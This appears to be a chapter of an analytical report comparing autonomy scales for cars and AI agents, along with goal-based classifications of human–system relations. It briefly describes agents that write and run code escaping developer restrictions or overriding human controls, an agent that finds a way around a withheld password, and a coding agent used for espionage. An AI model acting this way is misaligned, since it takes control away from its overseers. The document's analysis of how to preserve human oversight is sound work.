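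Vehicles have not been deployed in the order of the levels, which is consistent with the standard. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks were at Level 4 decades ago, and their task is technically much easier than that of a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather. According to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Waymo began offering Level 4 taxi rides in 2020, a year before Honda became the first company to sell a Level 3 car.

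But the critics have a point about the numbering, because the levels are ordered, even if not by quality. Each level from 1 to 4 adds to the work the system does, and Level 5 removes the limits on where the system can do it. The standard itself describes a "step-wise progression" through the levels, and an organisation that wanted purely nominal categories could have used names without numbers.

Popular summaries add to the confusion. The guide in Kommersant labels Level 2 "hands off", Level 3 "eyes off" and Level 4 "mind off". But the standard does not define Level 2 by whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and a Level 2 system can require the driver to hold it. "Eyes off" also leaves out the most important condition of Level 3, that the person must be able to take over.

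The standard calls its levels "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". For example, a feature that sometimes needs a remote person to take over does not meet the definition of Level 4, but it may still be safe and break no rules.

Governments nevertheless find the categories useful for writing rules. *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (天天值得买, 2026) reports that 11 carmakers and suppliers helped draft China's own recommended standard for grading driving automation. China has also approved a standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *Çin'in L3/L4 Otonom Sürüş Standardı Onaylandı*, a Turkish news report, it requires simulation, closed-course and road tests and sets rules for monitoring whether the driver takes over. When a rule applies from a certain level upwards, manufacturers have a reason to care which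 level they assign to their systems.

### The problem of Level 3

At Level 3, the driver does not have to watch the road but must take over when the system signals. Critics doubt that people who have stopped watching can take over reliably. The concern predates automated cars. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had great responsibility and very little to do.

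The standard distinguishes monitoring from what it calls "receptivity". A person in a Level 3 car does not have to look for problems, but has to notice a request to take over or an obvious failure, just as people can notice a fire alarm without listening for it. They should react if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls to one side, even without a request, but they need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

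The two demands are therefore compatible, but after hearing an alarm, the person still has to look up, understand the traffic and choose what to do. A Level 2 driver has the more tedious job of watching the road, but starts with more information than someone who has been reading for half an hour.

Standards for particular systems are meant to give the person enough time to take over. ISO's *Driving automation and safety systems* describes requirements for systems that drive on motorways and hand back control. Such a system must issue a request to take over before it switches off, then keep driving for a while. However, these requirements assume that the person is available and responsive, which critics of Level 3 question.

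The problem is more serious in some operating domains than in others. In a traffic jam moving at 20 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres in five seconds. At 100 km/h, it covers nearly 140 metres. Both systems could be Level 3, but expecting a person to take over is far more reasonable in the first.

A Level 3 car may also have a backup for when the person does not respond, such as stopping in its lane with its hazard lights on. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as part of the fallback. Stopping is better than continuing without a driver, but a stationary car in a freeway lane endangers the vehicles behind it. The best defence of Level 3 is therefore only that it accurately names a division of work that some manufacturers have chosen. Researchers still have to study whether people can do their share.

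### What a level leaves out about people

Koopman objects to the whole scale, arguing that people can learn little from a vehicle's level about how humans are involved in operating it. Someone who knows only that a robotaxi is Level 4 cannot tell whether it has a test driver on board, how many remote staff are on duty, or who will come if it crashes.

A defender of the standard can reply that it covers many of these jobs elsewhere. Besides the user roles, SAE International lists "fleet operations" such as checking that vehicles are ready, handling emergencies, dealing with the police and carrying out repairs. The level also depends on whether the system relies on remote staff to provide the fallback.

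Still, Koopman is right that the level number doesn't show how much human work a system relies on. The standard has terms for much of that work, but a company can advertise "Level 4" without using any of them, and the level would be the same with ten remote assistants or a thousand.

The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues describe some of what the level omits. In SAE International's example, the remote assistant who identifies the empty bag is helping with analysis. If the hypothetical robotaxi proposes a path around the van and waits for approval, it has already done the analysis, and the person makes the decision. Both cars remain at Level 4 throughout, but the first assistant needs a clear picture of the object, while the second needs to see the proposed path and the oncoming traffic. A company therefore couldn't tell from the level alone which display to build for its control room.

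## Levels of autonomy for AI agents: what the user is left to do

A vehicle's level of automation describes how a system and a person divide one task, driving. A general-purpose agent may both repair software and book flights, so researchers defining levels for agents must first choose what to base them on. Since 2023, they have used tasks, roles, approvals and steps in a computer program. Most number their levels from 1 to 5, which makes the scales look more alike than they are.

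### What each scale counts

Morris and colleagues proposed an early scale in 2023, as part of a wider attempt to define levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of human intellectual work. As Lassiter and Bent summarise it, the scale describes the part that the AI plays:

1. A tool automates minor subtasks while a person keeps full control.
2. A consultant does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it.
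3. A collaborator works with a person as an equal, and they coordinate goals and tasks.
4. An expert leads the work, while a person gives guidance or does subtasks.
5. An agent is fully autonomous.

The last of these names is unfortunate, because most systems that people call agents are not fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues expect higher levels to become possible as AI becomes more capable, and they list typical risks for the levels. For example, people who rely on a writing tool at Level 1 may lose their own writing skills, and systems at Level 4 could displace workers on a large scale.

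*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to AI agents. The levels are based on how many tasks a system can perform without its "principal", the person or people directing it. An A.1 system performs a single task. An A.2 system performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 system performs most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical questions. An A.4 system performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system performs all tasks without oversight.

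This count can produce a very different rating from a scale based on the user's involvement. The calculator agent described earlier has high autonomy according to Feng and colleagues, but it would be A.1 here because it performs only one task.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and the range of its abilities. They give the same autonomy rating, A.3, to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it has tools. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would therefore treat the two alike, even though AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 for its effect on its surroundings, because it can affect only the game, and Claude scores 3.

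*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns levels to tasks instead of agents. It is a benchmark of 416 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. At Level 1 the user dictates each click, and at Level 2 the user states a goal but has to step in when something goes wrong. Level 3 tasks include surprises, such as pop-up windows, that the agent has to handle alone. Level 4 tasks require the agent to break a large goal into parts and coordinate several applications. A Level 5 agent would anticipate what the user wants without being told, but the benchmark has no Level 5 tasks yet.

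One of the best agents tested completed 48% of the Level 1 tasks, 14% at Level 2, 1% at Level 3 and none at Level 4. These results are for 2025 models and are now mainly of historical interest, but the human results are still useful for judging the scale. People working without an agent completed 96% of the Level 1 tasks but only about 60% at Level 4. The levels therefore partly measure how hard a task is, as well as how much of it a user can hand over.

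The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a simpler four-step scale, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce. The system either recommends an action without taking it, acts only if a person approves, acts unless a person intervenes, or acts with no human involvement. Like the ten-step scale for undersea work, this scale suits a single action better than a whole job.

Stanford researchers published a Human Agency Scale in 2025 that runs in the opposite direction. At H1 the agent handles a task alone, and at H5 it needs a person's continuous involvement. Soder and colleagues also proposed levels of autonomy that year, aiming to divide legal liability.

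| Scale | What it counts | Lowest step | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Tool | Fully autonomous agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Tasks performed without the principal | None | All, without oversight |
| Chen and colleagues | What a task demands of the agent | Carrying out dictated clicks | Acting without an instruction |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator | Observer |
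| OECD | A person's say over an action | Only the person acts | The system acts alone |
| Human Agency Scale | Human involvement | None | Continuous |

Scales can use the same word for opposite roles. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is the consultant at Level 2, as when a lawyer occasionally asks a chatbot a question. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant at Level 3, as when an agent drafting a contract asks the lawyer which clauses matter most to her client.

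The two scales also place "collaborator" at different levels. Morris and colleagues use it to describe the AI at Level 3, while Feng and colleagues use it to describe the user at Level 2. If a company advertises a "Level 3 agent" without naming the scale, customers can't tell what the product leaves them to do.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) base their levels on how much control a model has over the program that contains it. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's text. At the second, the model's output determines which of two paths the program takes. At the third, the model can select a function and supply its inputs, and at the fourth, it can determine what the program does next and whether it continues. At the highest level, the only one they call "fully autonomous",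 the model writes and runs new code.

They begin by observing that each step up in autonomy transfers some control from people to the system. The underlying models make mistakes, which do more damage as the system gains control. At a low level, the system might choose the wrong tool. Over a long series of actions, one mistake can lead to others, and people then have to sort out the result.

The researchers also see a security risk in full autonomy. Below the top level, developers write all the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes and runs its own code, so it may get around such limits in ways its developers did not foresee, or override the controls that people have set. The researchers conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit, and they prefer systems that leave people some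 control.

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. Some proponents of full autonomy say it would help researchers understand human intelligence, or that AI could compensate for human errors. Others expect AGI to be fully autonomous and hope it will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI.

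The security argument is the strongest part of their case because it identifies a specific protection that developers lose at the top level. However, they define that level inconsistently. One definition includes any model that creates and runs new code, while another includes only systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes a test and runs it in a sealed copy of a project meets the first definition, even if its user approves every run, so a ban based on it would cover many ordinary coding agents. The second definition fits the argument much better, since the danger comes from code that escapes the developers' restrictions.

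Under the second definition, these researchers also disagree less with others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel oppose full autonomy unless people have contained the system's effects, limited its capabilities and robustly aligned it with human aims. Feng and colleagues think the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but accept that careful development may be justified in a closed environment such as a simulation. They add that a user's intervention could sometimes make the result worse, for example if the information is too complex for the user to understand.

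Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for keeping people in a position to check and refuse, but it doesn't help decide whether an agent should be allowed to write code, because a person can check the agent's code before it does anything irreversible.

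### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues turn their five user roles into levels, and list the controls that each one requires.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Management of the plan; the power to start or approve each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | A way to take over work and hand it back; a shared view of progress |
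| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Ways to give detailed feedback as well as simple approval |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Approval of consequential actions; a way to set when the agent must ask |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | An emergency off switch |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes one agent handling the same request in five ways to show that the levels do not depend on the technology. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In all five cases, the agent has the same model, computer and tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents.

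At Level 1, the user plans the research and the agent assists. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests search terms. The user reads the reports in the results and can click a button to have one summarised. After downloading data, the user starts writing code to analyse it, and the agent offers to complete the lines. The agent carries out a suggestion only if the user approves it.

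At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user keeps the data analysis and gives the agent the reading, and they work at the same time in a shared document. When the agent can't open an article behind a paywall, it notifies the user, who tells it to skip the article. If the agent invents references or keeps repeating the same search, the user can take over its part.

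A Level 3 agent does most of the work. It proposes a plan, which the user can change only by asking. For instance, if the user wants to see the research questions before the agent looks for data, the agent removes the data step. As it works, it asks which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment on the document, pause the agent and ask it to redo a step, but may have no way to take over.

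At Level 4, the user specifies in advance which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. It chooses its own sources and data, and contacts the user only when it needs something like a password or is about to take a consequential action. If the user does not supply a password for an analysis tool, the agent finds a method that does not need one.

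At Level 5, the agent turns the request into a finished report without help. It changes its plan when it meets an obstacle, writes and runs the analysis, and revises the text several times. The user can read a log of what the agent is doing and switch the agent off, but cannot correct it.

Choosing a format for the report shows the difference between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 agent asks the user what the report should be like, while a Level 4 agent proposes a casual document with bullet points and asks for a yes or no. Both agents contact the user once, so counting messages would not distinguish them.

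No level is best for every job. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and Levels 1 and 2 suit people who want to learn a skill by practising it. Level 4 is useful when a job involves many small decisions and a wrong one does little harm. But the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and a user who has lost interest may approve them without thinking.

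Agents at different levels of autonomy may pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a Level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. In a safety test without a user, only the Level 5 agent would appear capable of earning money, but in practice the two agents' risks are similar.

### How an assisted evaluation works

Most tests of agents measure how many tasks an agent completes alone. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, either a person or another AI agent, stands by to help. The test measures the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a chosen pass mark.

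Suppose, for example, that a developer tests an agent on 100 office tasks with a pass mark of 80%:

1. The agent works alone and completes 55 tasks. If it had completed at least 80, it would be Level 5.
2. In the next round, the user also approves or rejects actions, as at Level 4. The agent completes 72 tasks, which is still too few.
3. The user now gives advice and preferences as well, as at Level 3. The agent completes 84 tasks and passes.
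4. The developer reads the record of what the user did, compares it with the description of each level, and rates the agent Level 3.

If the agent had failed again, the user would have shared the work in the next round, as at Level 2, and directed it in the last, as at Level 1. A Level 1 rating can therefore take five rounds. To save money, the developer can start with the level that seems most likely, then give less help if the agent passes or more if it fails. In this example, the agent would pass at Level 3 with 84% and fail at Level 4 with 72%, so the developer would reach the same answer in two rounds instead of three.

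The rating depends heavily on the pass mark. If the mark were 70%, the same agent would pass with only the user's approvals and be Level 4. The rating also depends on the model. If the developer switched to a better model that completed 82 tasks without the user, the agent would become Level 5, even though the user's screen and buttons stayed the same.

| | Alone | With approvals | With consultation | Level at 80% pass mark | Level at 70% pass mark |
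|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 72% | 84% | 3 | 4 |
| Better model | 82% | Not tested | Not tested | 5 | 5 |

The agent's score can also depend on who helps it. With good advice, an accountant might raise the original agent's score on tax forms to 84%, while a novice might raise it only to 75%. With the novice, the agent would fail at Level 3 and need another round. The rating therefore describes an agent working with a particular kind of user, so a developer should choose test users who resemble the product's customers.

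### Is autonomy a design decision?

The example with the better model is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' main claim that developers can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. The developer changed only the model, and the rating rose from 3 to 5, so the test seems to measure capability.

The problem is that Feng and colleagues describe what the test measures in two different ways. They first say that it should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", and then that it finds the minimum "needed" to pass. The involvement an agent requests depends largely on how its developer designed it, whereas the minimum it needs depends largely on how good it is at the work.

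The two can differ in either direction. A developer may program a very capable agent to wait for approval before every action. If nobody answers, the agent stops at its first request and completes nothing. Once a user approves its actions, it passes easily, and the record shows that it asked every time, which is typical of Level 1. In this case the test detects the design, provided that the evaluator reads the record and doesn't just note the round in which the agent passed.

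An agent whose only user control is an off switch is Level 5 by design. If it completes only 55% of the tasks alone, it fails the first round of the procedure. The user cannot help it in the later rounds because it has no approval button and nowhere to type advice, so it never gets a level. Yet this is the kind of agent a buyer would most want to know about.

The simplest solution is to record two values. One is the level of the design: what the agent asks of its user and which controls it provides. The other is the least involvement with which it reaches a stated pass mark. The comparison between them is often more useful than either alone:

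- An agent designed for Level 5 that needs the help of Level 3 is a poor product, since its users cannot give it the help it needs.
- An agent designed for Level 3 that could pass at Level 5 asks for advice it can do without. This may waste the user's time, or it may be what the user wants, for example because they are learning the work or are accountable for it.

With this distinction, the claim that autonomy is a design decision holds for the first value, the design level. The original agent and its replacement have the same design level because they offer the same controls and ask the same questions. The assisted evaluation mostly provides the second value, which is a sensible basis for choosing the design.

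An evaluator would need another method to establish the design level. Feng and colleagues mention inspecting an agent's code, which takes few resources but does not show how the agent and its user interact. An evaluator could also examine records of real use. Lassiter and Bent list a "human intervention rate", how often a supervisor has to approve, undo or correct something. This rate would not show whether people gave expert advice or just clicked "yes".

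### Use of the levels in 2026

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) wrote for the Responsible AI Institute, adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues. It is for organisations that want to assess agents they have built themselves. The assessor reads the descriptions of the levels and selects the best fit, without running an assisted evaluation. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high.

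The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other dimensions, such as whether people can reverse its actions and how sensitive its data is. A single score of 3 makes the agent high risk, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset a serious problem. A Level 1 agent whose operator approves every action would still be high risk if those actions were irreversible.

Under these rules, the autonomy level has little influence on the result and serves mostly as a second check on something the framework has already scored. Levels 3 and 4 can only raise a borderline agent from low to medium risk, but an agent is already medium risk if it scores 2 on any dimension. Level 5 always means high risk, but human supervision is one of the twelve dimensions, and an agent without real-time oversight already scores 3 on it.

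This caution about relying on the level is reasonable. Liu and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent to spy on about 30 targets. The agent carried out 80–90% of the attack by itself. A lower level of autonomy would have given the attackers more work, but they would also have been the ones approving the agent's actions. Judging risk by how involved the user is means assuming that the user wants to prevent harm.

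Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) define their own scale in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*. A metamodel is a set of concepts for describing how a team works, such as who performs a task and which rules apply. Their scale is based on whether a team member, human or AI, has the authority to do each of four things: perform a task, break it into smaller ones, start new tasks, and change how the team works together.

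At AL0, the lowest level, an AI has none of these powers. At AL1 it only makes suggestions, and at AL2 it can perform assigned tasks. At AL3 it can also break them into smaller tasks and start those, while people approve critical decisions. At AL4 it can reorganise the collaboration itself, for example by bringing in another agent.

They differ from the other scales mainly in that an agent has no permanent level. Its authority depends on the task, the setting and how the team has agreed to work. The same coding agent might be AL3 when it builds a prototype and AL1 when it prepares an update for a hospital. Feng and colleagues also hold that people can choose how much autonomy to allow, but here the choice belongs to the team using the agent as well as to its developer.

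Hasan and colleagues also match their levels roughly to Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps. AL2 corresponds to steps 5 and 6, so it includes both an agent that waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time. A team that adopted the scale would have to specify which kind it meant. Hasan and colleagues describe their work as a vision and illustrate it with a single tool for analysing software requirements. They have not yet tested whether the scale helps a team work better.

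### Classifying the coding agent

In the invented case, the coding agent repairs the library while the engineer is in a meeting. Suppose it is designed to contact the engineer only when it cannot continue, for example to ask how to handle the date 29 February 1900. The engineer is then an approver, and the agent is Level 4 in Feng and colleagues' classification. If the engineer could only read the agent's log and switch it off, the agent would be Level 5.

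The level depends on what the agent would have asked and what the engineer could have done about it. The engineer's absence alone does not determine the level, because a Level 3 agent might also have finished the repair during the meeting if it had no reason to ask for advice.

Other scales place the same agent as follows:

| Scale | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Expert, Level 4 | It leads the work and the engineer gives guidance |
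| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | It does most of the work but needs input on critical questions |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous, on their broader definition | It writes code and runs it |
| Chen and colleagues | Level 3 | The task requires it to handle surprises without supervision |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL3 | It divides the repair into smaller tasks and starts them |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The agent starts only when the engineer calls on it, so it also fits Morris and colleagues' "consultant" level. Under Mitchell and colleagues' narrower definition, it is not fully autonomous as long as the company restricts which code it can run and where.

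The Level 4 rating does not count the administrator's approval of the agent's first contact with each project, because the administrator is not the agent's user. If the company dropped this approval, the agent would still be rated Level 4, but nobody would check whether projects welcomed its contributions.

The TrustX framework would probably show more of the risk. Level 4 alone suggests medium risk, but one of the framework's twelve dimensions is how far the agent can reach into other systems. An agent that acts on third-party systems scores 3 on that dimension. The library belongs to someone else, so the coding agent is high risk on the general scoring, however closely the engineer supervises it.

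## Cooperation, assistance, competition and confrontation: classifying by goals

The coding agent's Level 4 rating describes what the agent leaves to the engineer. It doesn't cover the volunteer maintainer, who spends an hour checking the agent's work, or the junior programmer, who gets less practice. Classifying these relationships requires knowing what each person is trying to achieve and whether the system's work helps or gets in the way. This approach comes from research on people driving ordinary cars.

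### Drivers who get in each other's way

In 2006, Frédéric Vanderhaegen and colleagues analysed how car drivers cooperate and compete. Lorente and colleagues restate their definitions roughly as follows:

- **Cooperation:** people with conflicting goals act to make everyone's activities easier and reduce the interference between them.
- **Assistance:** an extreme form of cooperation that concentrates on one person's goal.
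- **Competition:** people whose goals interfere with each other use that interference to succeed themselves.
- **Confrontation:** an extreme form of competition in which the conflict leads to a dispute.

Suppose two drivers both want to be in front where their lanes merge. If one slows a little and the other signals early and moves over promptly, they are cooperating. If one accelerates and counts on the other to brake, they are competing. If the other driver then refuses to brake, holds down the horn and forces the first car towards the kerb, they are in a confrontation. A driver who stops to let a bus pull out, and gains nothing from it, is assisting the bus driver.

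The two drivers at the merge have conflicting goals whether they cooperate or compete, so classifying their relation also depends on what they do about the conflict. In the everyday sense of cooperation, by contrast, people usually work towards a shared goal.

Some researchers score drivers instead of sorting them into categories. Robohub's *Predicting people's driving personalities* describes an algorithm that uses a short stretch of another car's motion to predict whether its driver will be cooperative, altruistic or egoistic. It scores drivers on a continuum between care for themselves and care for others. In the team's scenarios, merging cars were more competitive than cars that were not merging.

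An automated vehicle can use such a score to predict whether the next driver will make room. But the score describes the driver's behaviour rather than their relation to a particular vehicle, and a driver who refuses to make room for a robotaxi may let in an ambulance a minute later.

### Why a driver might choose to compete

Vanderhaegen and colleagues analysed drivers' behaviour with a benefit-cost-deficit model originally used to study deliberate rule-breaking. Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa applied it to "barrier crossings", safety violations such as bypassing a guard on a machine. The benefit is what the person gains immediately, the cost is a drawback the person accepts, such as extra effort, and the deficit is the unacceptable loss if the action goes wrong.

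Millot and Vanderhaegen (2008), in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, combine these into the utility of an action *s*:

U(s) = p(s)[αB + βC] + (1 − p(s))γD + ε

Here p(s) is the probability that the person keeps the situation under control. B, C and D are the benefit, cost and deficit, and α, β and γ are the weights the person gives them. The term ε allows for mistakes in the person's estimates.

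Suppose a driver is thinking of accelerating to close a gap before another car can merge. She values arriving sooner at 4, the effort at −1 and a collision at −60. For simplicity, all the weights are 1 and ε is 0. If she thinks she has a 95% chance of avoiding a collision, the utility is:

0.95 × (4 − 1) + 0.05 × (−60) = −0.15

If she thinks the chance is 99%, the utility of closing the gap rises to 2.37. Letting the other car in has a utility of 0.5, because it keeps traffic moving and carries almost no risk. She should therefore let it in if she is 95% confident but close the gap if she is 99% confident.

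Lorente and colleagues observe that designers have made current automated vehicles defensive and risk-averse to prevent accidents. A driver who expects a robotaxi to brake every time can set p(s) close to 1. In this model, the robotaxi's caution gives her a reason to compete with it, though only experiments in traffic can establish whether drivers do so.

*Towards Levels of Cooperation* (Pacaux-Lemoine and Vanderhaegen, 2013) uses the same model to assess what someone might gain or lose by cooperating. But the model is better for explaining choices than for classifying relations, because a classifier can detect that a driver accelerated but not how bad she thinks a collision would be.

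### Cooperation as managing interference

Hoc, working in cognitive psychology, developed an account of cooperation in which an agent can be a person or a machine. Millot and Vanderhaegen quote the definition he proposed with Millot: two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other, and each tries to detect and deal with this interference to make the other's activities easier.

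Interference between two agents is positive when they share a goal, and negative when their goals conflict or they need the same resource. Hoc's account therefore covers a pilot and an autopilot that both keep an aircraft level, as well as two drivers who want the same gap in traffic.

Under this account, a cooperating agent must be able to manage interference, which requires coordination, and to facilitate the other's goals, which Millot and Vanderhaegen call "generous" behaviour. They distinguish both abilities from the know-how to do the task itself. Software could be excellent at repairing code and still cooperate badly, for example by sending a maintainer 40 correct changes in one evening.

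Experiments in simulated air traffic control tested this kind of cooperation. Fifteen controllers, nine of them experts, dealt with 54 conflicts, in which planes might come too close together. They worked first without a decision aid and then with one that could detect every conflict but resolve only those between two planes. In one version, the controllers decided which conflicts to give the aid. In another, the software allocated the work based on an estimate of how demanding it was, and the controllers could not change this.

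| Conflicts allocated to the controllers | No aid | Controllers allocate the work | Software allocates the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Handled correctly once detected | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| Detected and handled correctly | 73% | 85% | 92% |

The group was small, and the percentages cover only the conflicts left to the controllers, who presumably did better partly because they had less to do. Still, the results show why a classifier should record who has control separately from whose goals the system serves. In the version that worked best, controllers had the least say over the allocation, but they and the software were working towards the same goal of keeping planes apart.

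*Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies Hoc's account to cars. It treats the driver and the automation as separate agents that pursue their own goals while trying to make a shared task easier. Their interference is positive when each checks the other, as when a car warns a driver who drifts out of lane and the driver corrects a car that follows the wrong road marking. It is negative when they conflict. Lane centring, for example, can pull the steering wheel back when a driver moves over to give a cyclist more room.

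The paper suggests that many of the psychological problems with such automation come from poor communication between driver and system. In the cyclist example, the driver and the designer both want a safe journey. The conflict arises because the system has no information about why the driver moved over.

An AI agent's "goal" can simply be the task someone set it, and "success" can mean completing that task, so classifying by goals doesn't require a machine to want anything.

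### Four ways to engage with generative AI

Research on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, led to a very different set of categories. Shi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *An HCI-Centric Survey and Taxonomy of Human-Generative-AI Interactions*, started with 12,076 papers and selected 291. One part of their taxonomy sorts systems into four levels of engagement:

1. **Passive:** the system generates content from a user's profile or preferences without direct interaction. An example is a system that produces immersive news.
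2. **Deterministic:** the user does little more than start and stop the system, which determines the result. One such system tests how well someone reads and generates the best font for them.
3. **Assistive:** the system offers suggestions, summaries or ideas, and the user produces the final work. Examples are auto-completion for writers and a debugger for programmers.
4. **Collaborative:** both contribute to the final product, for example by composing a melody together. Shi et al. describe this as the most common design.

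They illustrate the difference with story writing. At the passive level, the system writes the story. At the assistive level, the system may suggest a plot, but the user writes the text.

The paper itself orders two of the levels in different ways. An introductory passage lists collaborative engagement before assistive engagement on a scale of how closely the output depends on what the user does, but the detailed descriptions put assistive at Level 3 and collaborative at Level 4. Both orders make sense, because users write more of the story themselves with an assistive system but share more of the work with a collaborative one.

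Competition does not appear at any level, most likely because of how Shi and colleagues selected papers. They excluded work in which nobody interacted with the system, and they studied people who were using it to make something. That leaves out people such as an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator without ever using it. The survey mentions a shrinking job market only in its discussion of ethics, a subject that just 21 of the 291 papers addressed.

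Two later schemes for generative AI also lack a category for someone who loses work to a system, because both are about working with one. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (2024) keeps three of the earlier levels and divides collaboration into taking turns and working simultaneously. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) distinguishes AI as a tool, a partner and an autonomous agent.

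### The six archetypes

In April 2026, Lorente and colleagues combined the categories for drivers with those for generative AI. They call Shi et al.'s fourth level "cooperative", although Shi and colleagues reserve "cooperation" for cases where the user and the system share a goal and contribute in the same format. They also add competition and confrontation, which brings the total to six relational archetypes. The last column below classifies each example by goals alone, using the definitions for drivers and Hoc's account.

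| Archetype | Example from Lorente and colleagues | By goals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | An agent monitors emails in the background and filters notifications | Assistance |
| Deterministic | An agent follows a fixed procedure, such as making regular backups of emails | Assistance |
| Assistive | An agent summarises meetings or organises files | Assistance |
| Cooperative | An agent analyses large amounts of data with guidance from a human expert | Cooperation |
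| Competitive | A coding agent competes with junior developers to help the same senior engineers | Competition, if someone uses the interference |
| Confrontational | An agent that moderates content deletes comments against their writers' will | Confrontation |

They draw two preliminary conclusions. The first is that the earlier list of archetypes lacked competition, and that adding it, with confrontation as its extreme, completes the list. The second is that one system can have several of these relations at once, because it affects people with different goals. For instance, an agent that helps a research department develop hypotheses may be competing with scientists who would otherwise do that work.

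The point about competition is an improvement because a company that asks only how its customers engage with an agent will miss the people who lose work to that agent. The point about simultaneous relations is just as important because it is the reason for classifying person–system pairs instead of products.

The six archetypes are probably incomplete, because none describes a person whom a system simply burdens. For example, a maintainer who spends an hour checking an unwanted change is not competing with the agent that sent it, and she may not be in a dispute with anyone.

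### Two scales under one set of names

The archetypes combine who shapes the work with whose goals it serves, but "passive" and "deterministic" describe only who shapes the work. The email filter and the backup agent help their users in much the same way, but their categories specify so little about goals that a harmful system could fit just as well. For example, software that secretly records what an employee types and reports it to a manager also runs in the background without direct interaction.

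Sources use "assistive" or "assistance" to describe either how much a system contributes or whose goal it serves. For Shi and colleagues, an assistive system contributes ideas but little of the final product. Vanderhaegen and colleagues' definition, which is for drivers, is that assistance concentrates on one person's goal, whoever does the work. An agent that writes a complete report for its user is assisting under this definition, but it does too much to be assistive under Shi and colleagues'. *From Prompts to Context* also uses "assistive" for limited involvement, describing tools that speed up work under close supervision.

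The competitive example does not fit the definition for drivers, under which competitors use the interference between their goals to succeed. A coding agent that repairs a fault does not use the fact that a junior programmer wanted the same job. If the company chose the agent to save on wages, the company could reasonably be called the competitor, but classifying the relationship would then require examining the company's decision as well as the agent's behaviour.

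Lorente and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is preliminary. They have not yet tested it, and plan to study which archetypes are most common, how users experience them and how often they occur together. Whose goals count also remains unresolved.

### A rule for each person–system pair

The following rule is a suggestion, and nobody has tested it. It keeps the categories based on goals and leaves the division of work to levels and roles. For each person–system pair, a classifier names one of the person's goals and asks:

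1. If the system succeeds at its task, does this help the person's goal, leave it alone or hinder it?
2. Does either side act on that effect, and if so, how?

The system's side includes the people who design and run it. The answers lead to a category:

| Effect on the person's goal | Nobody acts on it | A side acts to make the other's activities easier | A side acts to gain from the interference or to stop the other |
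|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Incidental benefit | Assistance if the effort serves one side's goal; cooperation if each side helps the other | Not applicable |
| Leaves alone | No relation | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Hinders | Unanswered hindrance | Cooperation if both sides do this; accommodation if only one does | Competition; confrontation if it becomes a dispute |

"Accommodation" covers a common situation that the six archetypes leave out, in which only one side adapts. For example, a robotaxi pulls out and the driver behind has to brake. Calling this cooperation would wrongly imply that the robotaxi adapted too, and would not fit Hoc's definition, which requires each side to try to help the other.

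The rule also partly determines whose goals count. The classifier includes everyone found by following the task from start to finish and records each goal separately, so the engineer's free morning does not cancel the maintainer's lost hour. Anyone who later has to decide which matters more, for example to set company policy, can consider both entries.

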